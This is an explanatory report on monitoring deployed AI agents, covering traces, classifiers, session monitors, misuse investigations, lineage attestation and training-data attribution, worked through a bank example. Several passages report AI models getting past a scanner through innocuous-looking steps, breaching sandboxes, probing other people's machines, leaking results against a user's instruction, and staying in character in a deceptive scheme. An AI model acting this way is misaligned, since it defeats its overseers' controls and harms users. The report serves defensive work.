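| Prompt | `chat` span | Number of tokens the model received | The instructions and the ticket text |
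| Retrieved documents | `retrieval` span | Identifier of the collection searched | The text of the documents |
| Model | `chat` span | Model requested, model that answered, reason it stopped | What the model wrote |
| Tool calls | `execute_tool` spans | Name of the tool, timing, any error | What the agent sent to the tool and got back |
| Output | Last `chat` span and mail server log | Length of the reply, recipient | The text of the reply |

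Here is a short invented trace of a customer asking about a late payment:

| Start | Duration | Span | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 9.1 s | `invoke_agent support-agent` | Conversation `conv_4821` |
| 0.1 s | 0.3 s | `retrieval help-articles` | No error |
| 0.5 s | 1.9 s | `chat bank-support-8b` | 3,100 tokens in, 40 out; stopped to call a tool |
| 2.5 s | 0.2 s | `execute_tool open_account` | No error |
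| 2.8 s | 1.8 s | `chat bank-support-8b` | 3,900 tokens in, 40 out; stopped to call a tool |
| 4.7 s | 0.2 s | `execute_tool open_account` | No error |
| 5.0 s | 3.6 s | `chat bank-support-8b` | 4,700 tokens in, 260 out; stopped to call a tool |
| 8.7 s | 0.3 s | `execute_tool send_reply` | No error |

The model's input grows by 800 tokens after each lookup because the account details become part of the next prompt. The agent also opened two accounts to answer a question about one payment. The customer may also have a savings account, or something in the ticket may have sent the agent to a stranger's account. The trace doesn't show which, because it contains no text. OpenTelemetry makes recording messages optional and warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information. The bank may not need the messages here, because its account system logs which accounts the agent opened.

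The format is still changing, and OpenTelemetry labels these conventions "Development". According to a version history from the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.40 added the retrieval span and version 1.41 began to require a tool's name in the name of its span. An analyst who compares this month's traces with last year's could mistake a software update for a change in the agent's behaviour.

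### Classifiers that act during a request

A trace helps people investigate after the event. To stop harm as it happens, operators use *classifiers*, usually small models that score text for signs of a particular problem. A classifier can check a prompt before the main model receives it, an answer while the model is writing it, or a tool call before it runs. Output classifiers rescore the answer as it grows, and the software cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. Checking the answer helps because people can disguise a harmful request, but a useful answer usually has to discuss the harmful subject openly.

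In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a model with 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get round its refusals. The prompts succeeded 86 per cent of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4 per cent of the time with classifiers on both inputs and outputs. The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to computing costs. The tests were automated and limited to subjects that the classifiers covered, so they don't show how the classifiers would handle anything else.

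Older security products are a poor substitute. According to TechTarget's *What CISOs should know about AI runtime security*, traditional web application firewalls, which filter traffic to websites, can't detect malicious prompts.

A classifier also misses whatever its designers decided to let through. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two researchers who used Claude for computational work on toxins, mostly with medical aims, under state-supported programmes. The company's biology classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons of mass harm. The same research could produce a painkiller or a poison, and no classifier can infer the researcher's intentions from a technical question. Information about the people and institutions involved was more telling. Anthropic banned both accounts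 in May 2026 for breaking its rules on where customers may use Claude, and it now argues that only verified users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities.

### Reviewing whole sequences

The two lookups in the sample trace also show the weakness of checking one action at a time. The agent has permission to open accounts and to reply to the customer who wrote. A check on each tool call would therefore pass both lookups and the reply, even if the second account belonged to a stranger and the reply included its balance. A simple rule applied to the whole sequence would catch this by holding the reply if the agent has opened an account that the recipient doesn't own.

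The bank can write that rule because it knows in advance what the bad sequence looks like. OpenAI had no list of bad sequences for the long-running model that its staff tested internally in 2026. In one case OpenAI describes, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to a problem, and it tried to recover them from the computers running the evaluation. A scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then took several steps that each looked acceptable but together got past the scanner. It had written, in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner. Anyone reading the whole session would have had clear evidence of intent, though a later model might not write its plans so openly.

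OpenAI responded with a monitor that checks the session as it runs for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a security boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Asking the user is convenient, but they want the task finished, so they aren't an independent judge. A company would benefit from also sending each alert to its security team.

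To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, but OpenAI gives no figures, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier actions in the replays. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model found that something it needed had disappeared, and explored its user's other machines. It also tried, without success, to enter other employees' machines. A bank would probably rate the same behaviour by its support agent as more severe.

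OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer. A monitor that receives only the latest part of a session can miss earlier instructions too, so its operator should include the user's original restrictions in every check.

### Patterns across many conversations

Some misuse is invisible even in a complete session because the evidence is spread over many accounts. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in December 2024, was an early attempt to find such patterns without having staff read conversations. A model summarised each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then grouped similar summaries, and a model titled the groups and arranged them in a hierarchy for analysts to browse. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts writing text to manipulate search engine rankings, although none of the individual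 conversations broke Anthropic's rules. To protect privacy, Clio discarded groups that came from too few accounts, so it would miss a lone attacker with an unusual project.

Counting conversations helps because an operator can predict how many will look alike by coincidence. Suppose one honest conversation in 100,000 opens with a particular kind of request. An operator with 10 million conversations a day should expect about 100 that open this way. If 40,000 arrive, something other than coincidence is producing them, even if each one would pass any check on its own.

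A single conversation may not reveal a fraud, as a case that Anthropic found in April 2026 shows. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas that talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per person. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and nothing inside an exchange revealed the payments or the deception. In a few sampled cases the model's reasoning did identify the harm, but the model still stayed in character.

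Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time, and it can require users to verify their identity. It also searches for particular groups of users. One search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Searches like this need people who can judge the results, since most matches will be innocent. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and shared some of the results with the telecoms company Verizon for its 2026 report on data breaches.

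### An espionage campaign made of ordinary tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The group built software that split the work into small technical tasks for separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the copies didn't have the wider context.

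The pattern of requests revealed more than their content. At the peak, several requests arrived every second for a sustained period, faster than any person could have typed them. Far more data went into the model than came out as text. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files, because a person asking for advice would have received long explanations. An operator could calculate both measures from the timing and token counts in ordinary traces, without storing messages. Anthropic estimated that the AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose targets and approved the main steps.

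The campaign was already under way when its sustained activity triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations.

Anthropic had records only of what happened on Claude. These are an unreliable guide to what the group stole, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. The victims' own logs would be better evidence. Anthropic's report recommended that security teams adopt AI for defence, which Anthropic has a commercial interest in promoting. The report included no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other defenders could have checked against their logs, but Anthropic's September 2026 report lists such indicators for several cases.

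### Large-scale copying of model outputs

Aggregate monitoring has also produced Anthropic's most disputed findings, which concern *distillation*, or training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but Anthropic forbids others to distil Claude and doesn't sell access to it in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, it was accusing seven. The table lists those for which it gave a count.

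| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

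The columns cover different periods, so they don't give growth rates. Still, the February totals show why per-account limits are a weak defence. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, and a programmer using a coding agent can easily make that many requests in ordinary work.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. The prompts were highly repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills, such as coding and tool use. Some accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic used network addresses and request metadata to link the accounts to particular companies, and some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other AI companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. Timing was also useful, as nearly half of the traffic in MiniMax's campaign moved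 to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

Proxy services make attribution harder because they resell access through large pools of accounts and mix the traffic of several customers. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool, which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A count for one company therefore depends on how well Anthropic separated that company's requests from those of other customers.

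Anthropic's published numbers for Alibaba changed over the summer. A letter dated 10 June, seen by Reuters, gave 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. To reach 151 million for May to July, Alibaba would have needed at least 122 million more in the remaining eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since the September report gives a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic may also have attributed older traffic to Alibaba after further investigation.

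Nobody outside Anthropic can check the counts without its logs, and Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies, benefits from the conclusion. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that Anthropic used the February findings to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. WDBO reported that Anthropic was also planning to go public when it published the September report, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that copying by Alibaba could serve as proof of Claude's value. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek, but it is also a competitor.

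Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. China's Commerce Ministry responded to US accusations about a Moonshot model in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The ministry said that the claims lacked any actual evidence and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Large-scale copying likely took place, since the detection methods described are sound and matching reports from other companies add some weight. The exact totals and the split between companies are less certain.

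### Where prompts end up

The same investigation revealed a data leak that customers could not have seen in their own logs. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and returned Claude's answers as though its own model, Kimi, had written them. Anthropic says DeepSeek forwarded requests in a similar way. The requests included internal code, working login details for several large Chinese companies, and surveillance footage of one person. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers.

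A customer's trace would have recorded a call to Kimi and a response from Kimi. Software fills in OpenTelemetry's provider-name field from the best information it has, and OpenTelemetry warns that the value "may differ from the actual model provider". A span records where a request went first. If the provider passes the request on, only the provider and the eventual recipient have a record of the transfer.

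Employees can also send data out without leaving a span. If someone at the bank pastes a customer's ticket into a chatbot through a personal account, the bank's traces won't include it, because they cover only the bank's own agent. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 15 per cent of employees used generative AI on company devices at least once every 15 days. Of those, 72 per cent had signed up with a non-company email address, and 17 per cent used a company address without the company's login system. That leaves about 11 per cent of these users whose use the company could properly manage.

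These figures come from device and network records, so they miss use on private phones. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted around the start of 2025, almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy. Both sources predate the agents that companies adopted in 2026, and use has probably grown since. The bank's network log usually shows the chatbot's website and the amount of data sent, but encryption hides the text, so a 4-kilobyte message could be a request for a recipe or a customer's complete payment history.

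### A leak caused by retrieved text

Data can also leave because the agent reads something and acts on it. RAND recommends regular audits of the interactions with a model's interface as a control against prompt injection. But retrieved text can redirect an agent even when nobody intended harm. In an internal evaluation that OpenAI describes, a model was trying to speed up the training of a small language model, a task taken from a public benchmark. The leak passed through five points at which a record could exist:

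1. **Prompt.** The user's instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service.
2. **Retrieved text.** The benchmark's own instructions asked participants to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed these.
3. **Tool calls.** The model's environment blocked external access. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness and found one.
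4. **Egress.** The model opened public submission number 287, which contained its new method.
5. **Outside copies.** OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it.

A filter that searches retrieved documents for malicious text would have found none, because the benchmark's instructions were ordinary. They were a problem only because they conflicted with the user's restriction, so a monitor needed both texts to detect it. The best time to intervene was during the hour of attempts. Earlier models had given up at that stage, which may have made the sandbox look stronger than it was.

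For the bank, the equivalent would be a supplier's help page that asks readers to attach their full account history to any complaint. The agent could follow that request with no attacker involved. The `retrieval` span would identify the collection that contained the page, and the `send_reply` span would give the time of the message. Without the stored text, nobody could confidently connect the page to the message.

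### Training data in answers

The bank's register also listed the risk that the agent might repeat details it learned from old tickets. This has happened with public models. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word.

Suppose the agent's reply to one customer contains an account number that isn't theirs. It could have come from the customer's message, a retrieved document or a tool result. If the bank has stored the text of the request, staff can search all three. If the number is in none of them, the model either memorised it in training or made it up. Checking it against the list of real accounts doesn't settle which, because with 2 million accounts among 100 million possible eight-digit numbers, an invented number has a 2 per cent chance of matching a real one. If the number appears in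 the fine-tuning snapshot next to the same name that the agent gave, memorisation is by far the more likely explanation.

A bank that prefers not to keep customers' messages could store a hash of each account number that passes through the agent. It would have to compute the hashes with a secret key, because otherwise anyone could hash all 100 million possible numbers and look up the matches. The bank could also plant a few fictitious customers in the tickets before fine-tuning and set an output filter to look for their details. If any of these details appear in a reply, and no tool or document supplied them, the model must have memorised them. Real customers' details may not be safe even if the filter finds nothing, because the model may have memorised some tickets and not others.

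### Slowing the theft of weights

The weights themselves are one kind of data that the operator can protect by limiting how fast anything leaves. A large model's weights might take up 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes. If the servers that hold them can send no more than 1 megabyte a second to the outside, copying them takes

2,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB/s = 2,000,000 s ≈ 23 days

The limit doesn't prevent theft, but it gives monitoring time to detect a steady, unexplained flow of data. It wouldn't interrupt normal service, because text takes up so little data. At about 4 bytes per token, servers that write 100,000 tokens a second across all users send only 0.4 megabytes a second. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was introducing limits of this kind as it tightened security for Claude Opus 4.

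The 23-day estimate holds only if the limit covers all traffic leaving the system. If the limit applies separately to each of ten connections, a thief who uses all of them needs only 2.3 days. A thief could also store each weight less precisely and accept a slightly worse model. If this shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, the time falls from 23 days to about six. The security team therefore has to base its response time on the smallest useful copy of the model and the combined speed of every route out.

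The same limit protects the bank much less. Its model has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and copying them out at 1 megabyte a second would take less than four and a half hours. The model started as a public download, so the bank has more reason to worry about its customers' records. Copying out 400,000 of them at a kilobyte each would take less than seven minutes, which leaves almost no time to react. The bank therefore has to control which records the agent can open and where it can send them.

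Distillation also gets around the limit, because the copied material leaves as ordinary answers to paying customers. At an assumed 4 kilobytes per answer, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would total about 600 gigabytes over three months, or less than 0.1 megabytes a second on average. Only comparing accounts could reveal that flow.

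## Tracing a deployed model back to its data and training

Suppose the bank's agent tells a customer she has 30 days to dispute a card payment, although the bank's rule is 120 days. None of the help pages or account records in the stored request contains the wrong figure, so the agent probably learned it from old support tickets. The bank needs to find those tickets and any other models trained on them.

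It has logs from every stage, but they use different identifiers. The conversation trace records the model as `bank-support-8b`, a name shared by three successive versions. The job scheduler numbers the fine-tuning runs. The storage system lists a folder called `tickets-clean`, whose contents staff replace every quarter. An investigator could match these entries by date, but would get the wrong result if an engineer had restored an older version during an outage.

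Hashes make the match reliable because they don't depend on file names. If the fine-tuning run logs the hash of the weights it saves, and the server logs the hash of the weights it loads, the two hashes match only if the files are the same. *Lineage* is the recorded chain of such links from the source data, through each transformation, to the deployed model.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) recommends that a training record include the version and hash of each dataset, how the run sampled it, the scripts and settings, the software environment, the random seeds, the processor type, and the hashes of the training log and the finished model. Software can save all of this in moments during the run, but staff may be unable to reconstruct it a year later.

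An ordinary log entry is only as trustworthy as the people who can edit the log. An *attestation* is a signed statement that a given process ran on given inputs and produced given outputs. The signature exposes later changes, but the signer could still have written something false.

### What signatures, SLSA and bills of materials prove

Software companies use several kinds of signed or structured records, and developers have begun to adapt them to models. These records are easy to confuse because a supplier may offer any of them as proof that a model is safe.

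| Record | What a valid one establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model signature | The holder of a particular key approved these exact files | How anyone made the files |
| SLSA provenance | The process that the builder says produced the file | Whether the inputs were sound |
| in-toto attestations | The expected parties carried out the expected steps in the expected order | Whether any of those steps did harm |
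| AI bill of materials | The datasets, models, software and licences that the supplier lists | Whether the list is true and complete |

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing project as a crucial building block that needs other tools. A signature also helps only if the bank knows whose key it is checking. The impostor who copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have produced a valid signature by signing the files with their own key.

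SLSA (Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts) provides both guidelines for protecting the process that builds a program and a format for recording that process. Some developers had begun to use it for fine-tuning by early 2025. in-toto covers a sequence of steps, so a verifier can notice that someone skipped cleaning the tickets or cleaned them after the scan for personal data.

A bill of materials is more like a list of ingredients. It needn't include the data, which the bank could hardly publish. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends listing each dataset's identifier and hash, along with the transformations applied to it. Someone with legitimate access to the tickets can then use the hash to confirm that they are the ones listed. Other readers can see the hash but not the tickets.

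### How Atlas links the records

Atlas, which its three developers at Intel Labs described in February 2025, combines several of these tools into one chain. For the bank's quarterly fine-tuning, it would work like this:

1. A program called the attestation client hashes every file that goes into a step and every file that comes out.
2. The step runs inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the cloud company's administrators. The hardware also measures the firmware and software inside, so that others can compare them with the expected versions.
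3. The client writes a record of the inputs, the outputs and the process, and signs it with a key generated in the protected environment.
4. The client also puts the hash of the previous step's record into the new one before signing.
5. It sends the signed record to a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
6. Before the next step uses a file, a verifier checks the signature and the file's hash, then the evidence that the expected software ran, and finally the earlier records, as far back as the bank's policy requires.

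If H stands for the hash function, the record of step n is

recordₙ = sign(H(inputsₙ), H(outputsₙ), processₙ, H(recordₙ₋₁))

The last term links the records. If someone rewrites the record of how the bank cleaned its tickets, that record's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the fine-tuning record. To hide the change, they would have to forge every later record too.

The log makes that harder. It arranges the records in a *Merkle tree*, in which software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. For four records with hashes h₁ to h₄,

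root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

Anyone who saved an earlier root can check that the log still contains everything that was under it. The check is quick even for a large log. Showing that one record belongs to a tree of a million records takes about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

All this protects the bank against a cloud provider or a model-sharing site that tampers with its files, and makes it harder for a supplier to conceal a component. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the hardware works correctly and that whoever runs the log is honest. They exclude physical attacks and attacks through *side channels*, which leak secrets through clues such as timing.

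### How far the evidence goes

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on two small jobs, fine-tuning a BERT language model and BGE rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. Atlas added less than 8 per cent overhead to training. They call these performance results preliminary. The tests measured only overhead, and the team argues from Atlas's design that it would catch tampering.

The prototype also didn't protect computation on the graphics processor (GPU), where most of the training happens, though it did protect data moving between the GPU and the main processor. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out another weakness. Atlas hashes a whole dataset file at once, but training software usually reads a large dataset from disk piece by piece, in random order. Someone who controls the disk could change a ticket after Atlas has hashed the file and before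 the training software reads it.

Their own system, PAL\*M, hashes each record as the software reads it. It then multiplies the results together, which gives the same answer in any order, so the final value identifies the dataset however the run shuffled it. It also collects evidence from the GPU, which must have its own protected mode. The team used a single Nvidia H100. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from scratch and fine-tuned three newer models, the largest of which is the same size as the bank's. The table shows the time PAL\*M added as a share of each job's total time.

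| Job | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 0.014% | 5.61% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19% | 1.40% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B | 0.10% | 2.09% |
| Fine-tuning Phi-4-Mini | 0.17% | 2.27% |

Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.4 milliseconds in any job, so it adds little to long jobs such as training but a lot to short ones. When the team prepared a dataset on disk, the extra time made up 38 per cent of the total, so the job took about 60 per cent longer than it would have without PAL\*M. These percentages exclude the time added by the protected mode itself, because the comparison runs used it too. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that this mode noticeably delays a model's answers to users.

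Attested training therefore looks practical for a firm that fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. But Atlas and PAL\*M both leave training across several machines to future work, and companies train their largest models that way. Each machine could attest to its own share of the data, but a verifier would also need to know what to conclude if one machine had been compromised.

Hardware attestation has a further limit while the model is in service. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing systems attest only to the state in which the protected environment started. An attacker who exploits a bug inside it can later swap the weights, or send a request to a different model, without changing the evidence. The paper proposes a monitor that checks each relevant write to memory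 while the requested model runs, then attaches a pass or fail mark to the hashes of the input and output. A customer could use this to check that the model they paid for wrote the answer, which would expose the kind of forwarding that Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did. So far the team has tested the monitor only on decision trees and small neural networks. The largest took up 29 megabytes, and the bank's model is about 550 times that size. Average time per request rose by 7 per cent for the trees and more than doubled for the networks.

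*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) avoids special hardware by using a training platform as a neutral observer. Customers upload data and settings, and the platform does the training, hashes everything and signs a bill of materials, which takes about 0.4 seconds per job. The platform doesn't let customers run their own code, to keep them from interfering with the record. It supports only a few approved kinds of training job, none of them for language models.

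A third approach replaces the observer with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that a computation followed the rules but doesn't reveal the data. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite figures showing that this takes 518 to 4,200 times as long as ordinary training for one simple statistical model. Anyone who needs attested fine-tuning soon will probably have to choose between trusting a chip maker and trusting a platform.

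### From a wrong answer to an altered file

With linked records, the bank can trace the 30-day error backwards. The details in this table are invented, and the hashes are shortened to four characters.

| Question | Record | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights gave the answer? | Conversation trace and server start log | `bank-support-8b`, with weights `9c41` loaded on 3 March |
| Which run produced them? | Signed fine-tuning record | Run 27 saved `9c41`, starting from base model `e07a` and dataset `b3d2` |
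| What went into the dataset? | Signed cleaning record | Version 6 of the cleaning script made `b3d2` from 14 ticket exports |
| Which source had changed? | Intake records for two quarters | Export 9 holds only tickets closed in 2024, yet its hash went from `a8c0` to `51fe` |
| Who changed it? | Access log of the ticket system | A contractor's account edited 1,900 replies on 11 February |

When staff compare the two copies of export 9, they find that the edits replaced "120 days" with "30 days". The contractor may have been updating the rules for prepaid cards and applied the change too widely, or someone may have stolen the contractor's account. The bank can't tell which from the records, but it now knows whom to ask and which afternoon to ask about.

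Any missing record would have ended the search early. If the server hadn't logged the hash of the weights, staff would have had only a model name that three versions share. They could hash the file on the server today, but that would identify the right version only if nobody had replaced the file since the conversation.

Losing the fine-tuning record would be worse. The bank would have the weights and several old datasets but nothing to show which dataset was used, because weights don't contain a list of their training files. Staff could repeat the fine-tuning on each dataset and compare the results, but even the right dataset might not reproduce the weights exactly.

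The data also can't be recovered from its hash. If staff recorded `b3d2` but overwrote the folder, they could prove which dataset run 27 had used but couldn't read the tickets in it. If they kept the folder but had no intake hashes, they would find the wrong figure in the tickets but couldn't tell whether it had been there at intake.

The links also work forwards. Once the bank knows that export 9 is wrong, it can look up every dataset made from `51fe` and every model trained on those datasets, including any that another department built. This is probably the more common use, since a team usually learns that a source is bad before it has traced all the damage.

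### What publishers disclose about their models

The bank couldn't follow one branch of the trace. Run 27 started from base model `e07a`, a public download, and the bank's records go back no further. If the error had come from pretraining, the bank would have depended on whatever the publisher had disclosed.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined how much publishers on Hugging Face disclose. They ran an OWASP tool on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The tool turns each model's public page into a bill of materials and scores it out of 100. The mean score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7.

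Even that overstates how much a security team would learn. Every bill earned full marks in a category worth 20 points, which covers matters such as the bill's own format and serial number. Nearly every bill had a description of the model, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text. These are some of the other fields:

| Field | Share of bills that contain it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
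| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters (settings chosen by the developer) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Information about training | 0% |
| Performance metrics | 0% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The zeros are suspicious. If the tool had recognised a description of training for one model in a thousand, about 98 bills would contain one. Model pages often have sections on training, test results and intended use, and the Hugging Face data that Erfan and colleagues collected also has a place for test results. An exact zero across almost 98,000 models is more likely if the tool never fills in the field, at least from pages laid out as these were.

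Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. They checked 100 bills by hand, but they compared their own figures with the tool's reports and not with the model pages, so the check couldn't have revealed this problem. Reading just those 100 pages would show whether they contained the training information.

The figure for datasets is more believable because it varies with what publishers do. Of the bills that cite a research paper, 65 per cent name a dataset, compared with 35 per cent of the rest. The true share could be higher, since the tool may have missed some datasets mentioned only in running text. A name alone is weak evidence for a trace, because "LAION-5B" could refer to the withdrawn version or its replacement.

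These bills are also compiled after training, from what publishers chose to write. The platform built by Vandendriessche and colleagues produces a signed bill while it trains the model, so the publisher cannot leave anything out. If the bank can choose between two similar base models, a signed bill produced during training is more useful than a high completeness score.

### Good records of bad data

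A complete chain with valid signatures proves which files went through which steps, but, like a single matching hash, it doesn't prove that the files were harmless. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that a poisoned dataset in a valid format "will evade detection" by their platform. If the contractor had edited the tickets before the bank exported them, every signature would still have been valid and the wrong figure would have reached the model.

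*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls the verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data. This is a fair warning against treating a signature as proof that a model is safe, but it understates how much lineage helps an investigator. The bank's trace narrowed the search from 14 exports to one, and then to 1,900 edited replies, few enough for a small team to read.

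Lineage also can't show that those replies caused the wrong answer. Other tickets in the dataset might contain the same mistake, or the base model might have picked up a 30-day rule from another bank's website. Some systems keep records of individual training examples. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes one that records which examples a training run used. This would rule out any ticket the run never reached, but a ticket it did use may still not have affected the answer.

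### Estimating which examples caused an answer

*Training-data attribution* tries to measure that difference. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the aim as estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were removed or reweighted. An exact answer requires retraining the model without the example. In the PAL\*M experiments, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took about four and a half hours. Repeating that once for each of the bank's 100,000 tickets would take one GPU about 51 years.

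*Influence functions* estimate the answer without retraining. Let z be a training example, z′ the answer under investigation, and θ the finished weights. The influence of z on z′ is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H is now the *Hessian*, a table of how the gradient changes as the weights move. If the ticket and the answer call for similar changes to the weights, the score is high, and training on the ticket probably made the answer more likely. The Hessian corrects for the fact that the loss is more sensitive to some changes than to others. For 8 billion weights it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical method uses an approximation.

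The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train language models that far. Even the exact answer can depend on chance, because two runs on the same data with different random seeds produce different models.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the method finds the right examples anyway. They trained one small model on a corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical construction. If only the first model got a question right, the removed sentences had presumably taught it the answer. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for that question were among those removed.

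For one grammatical construction, up to 86 per cent did. For sentences such as "the boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30 per cent, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100 per cent. For facts, at most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves, such as Paris and France, and the best result in models trained on Wikipedia was 26 per cent.

The remaining sentences were not all mistakes. In the Wikipedia models, about two thirds of the top ten sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, and a model may well learn something about Paris from sentences that leave out France. The models were far smaller than the bank's, with at most 5.6 billion tokens of training data, and the researchers trained each only once. But it isn't clear that larger models make the problem easier. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which a document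 supporting the fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

A list of influential tickets is therefore useful for deciding what to read first, but it is poor grounds for accusing the contractor. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that the method could lead to unwarranted blame. Different methods can also produce different lists, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the possibility that someone could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. A company in a copyright dispute would have an obvious motive to do this.

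The bank has simpler options. Staff can search the dataset for "30 days", which takes seconds. Then they can restore the 1,900 original replies, fine-tune the model again and ask it the same question. This takes one training run instead of 100,000 because it tests all the edited tickets together. They should repeat it with a few different random seeds, in case the first result was due to chance. If the new versions answer 120 days and the old one still answers 30, the edits are almost certainly the cause. If the error persists, the bank will have to look at the rest of its tickets and at the base model, which its records don't cover.

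## From warning to response: detection delays in the incidents of 2026

The bank could trace its wrong answer only because someone had noticed it. A record is useful as a warning if a person or program reads it, recognises what it shows and tells someone with the authority to act. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and both companies published enough detail to check how well each step worked.

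OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but let them install software from Artifactory, a package server on its research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents turned the server into a message board and found ways onto the internet. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

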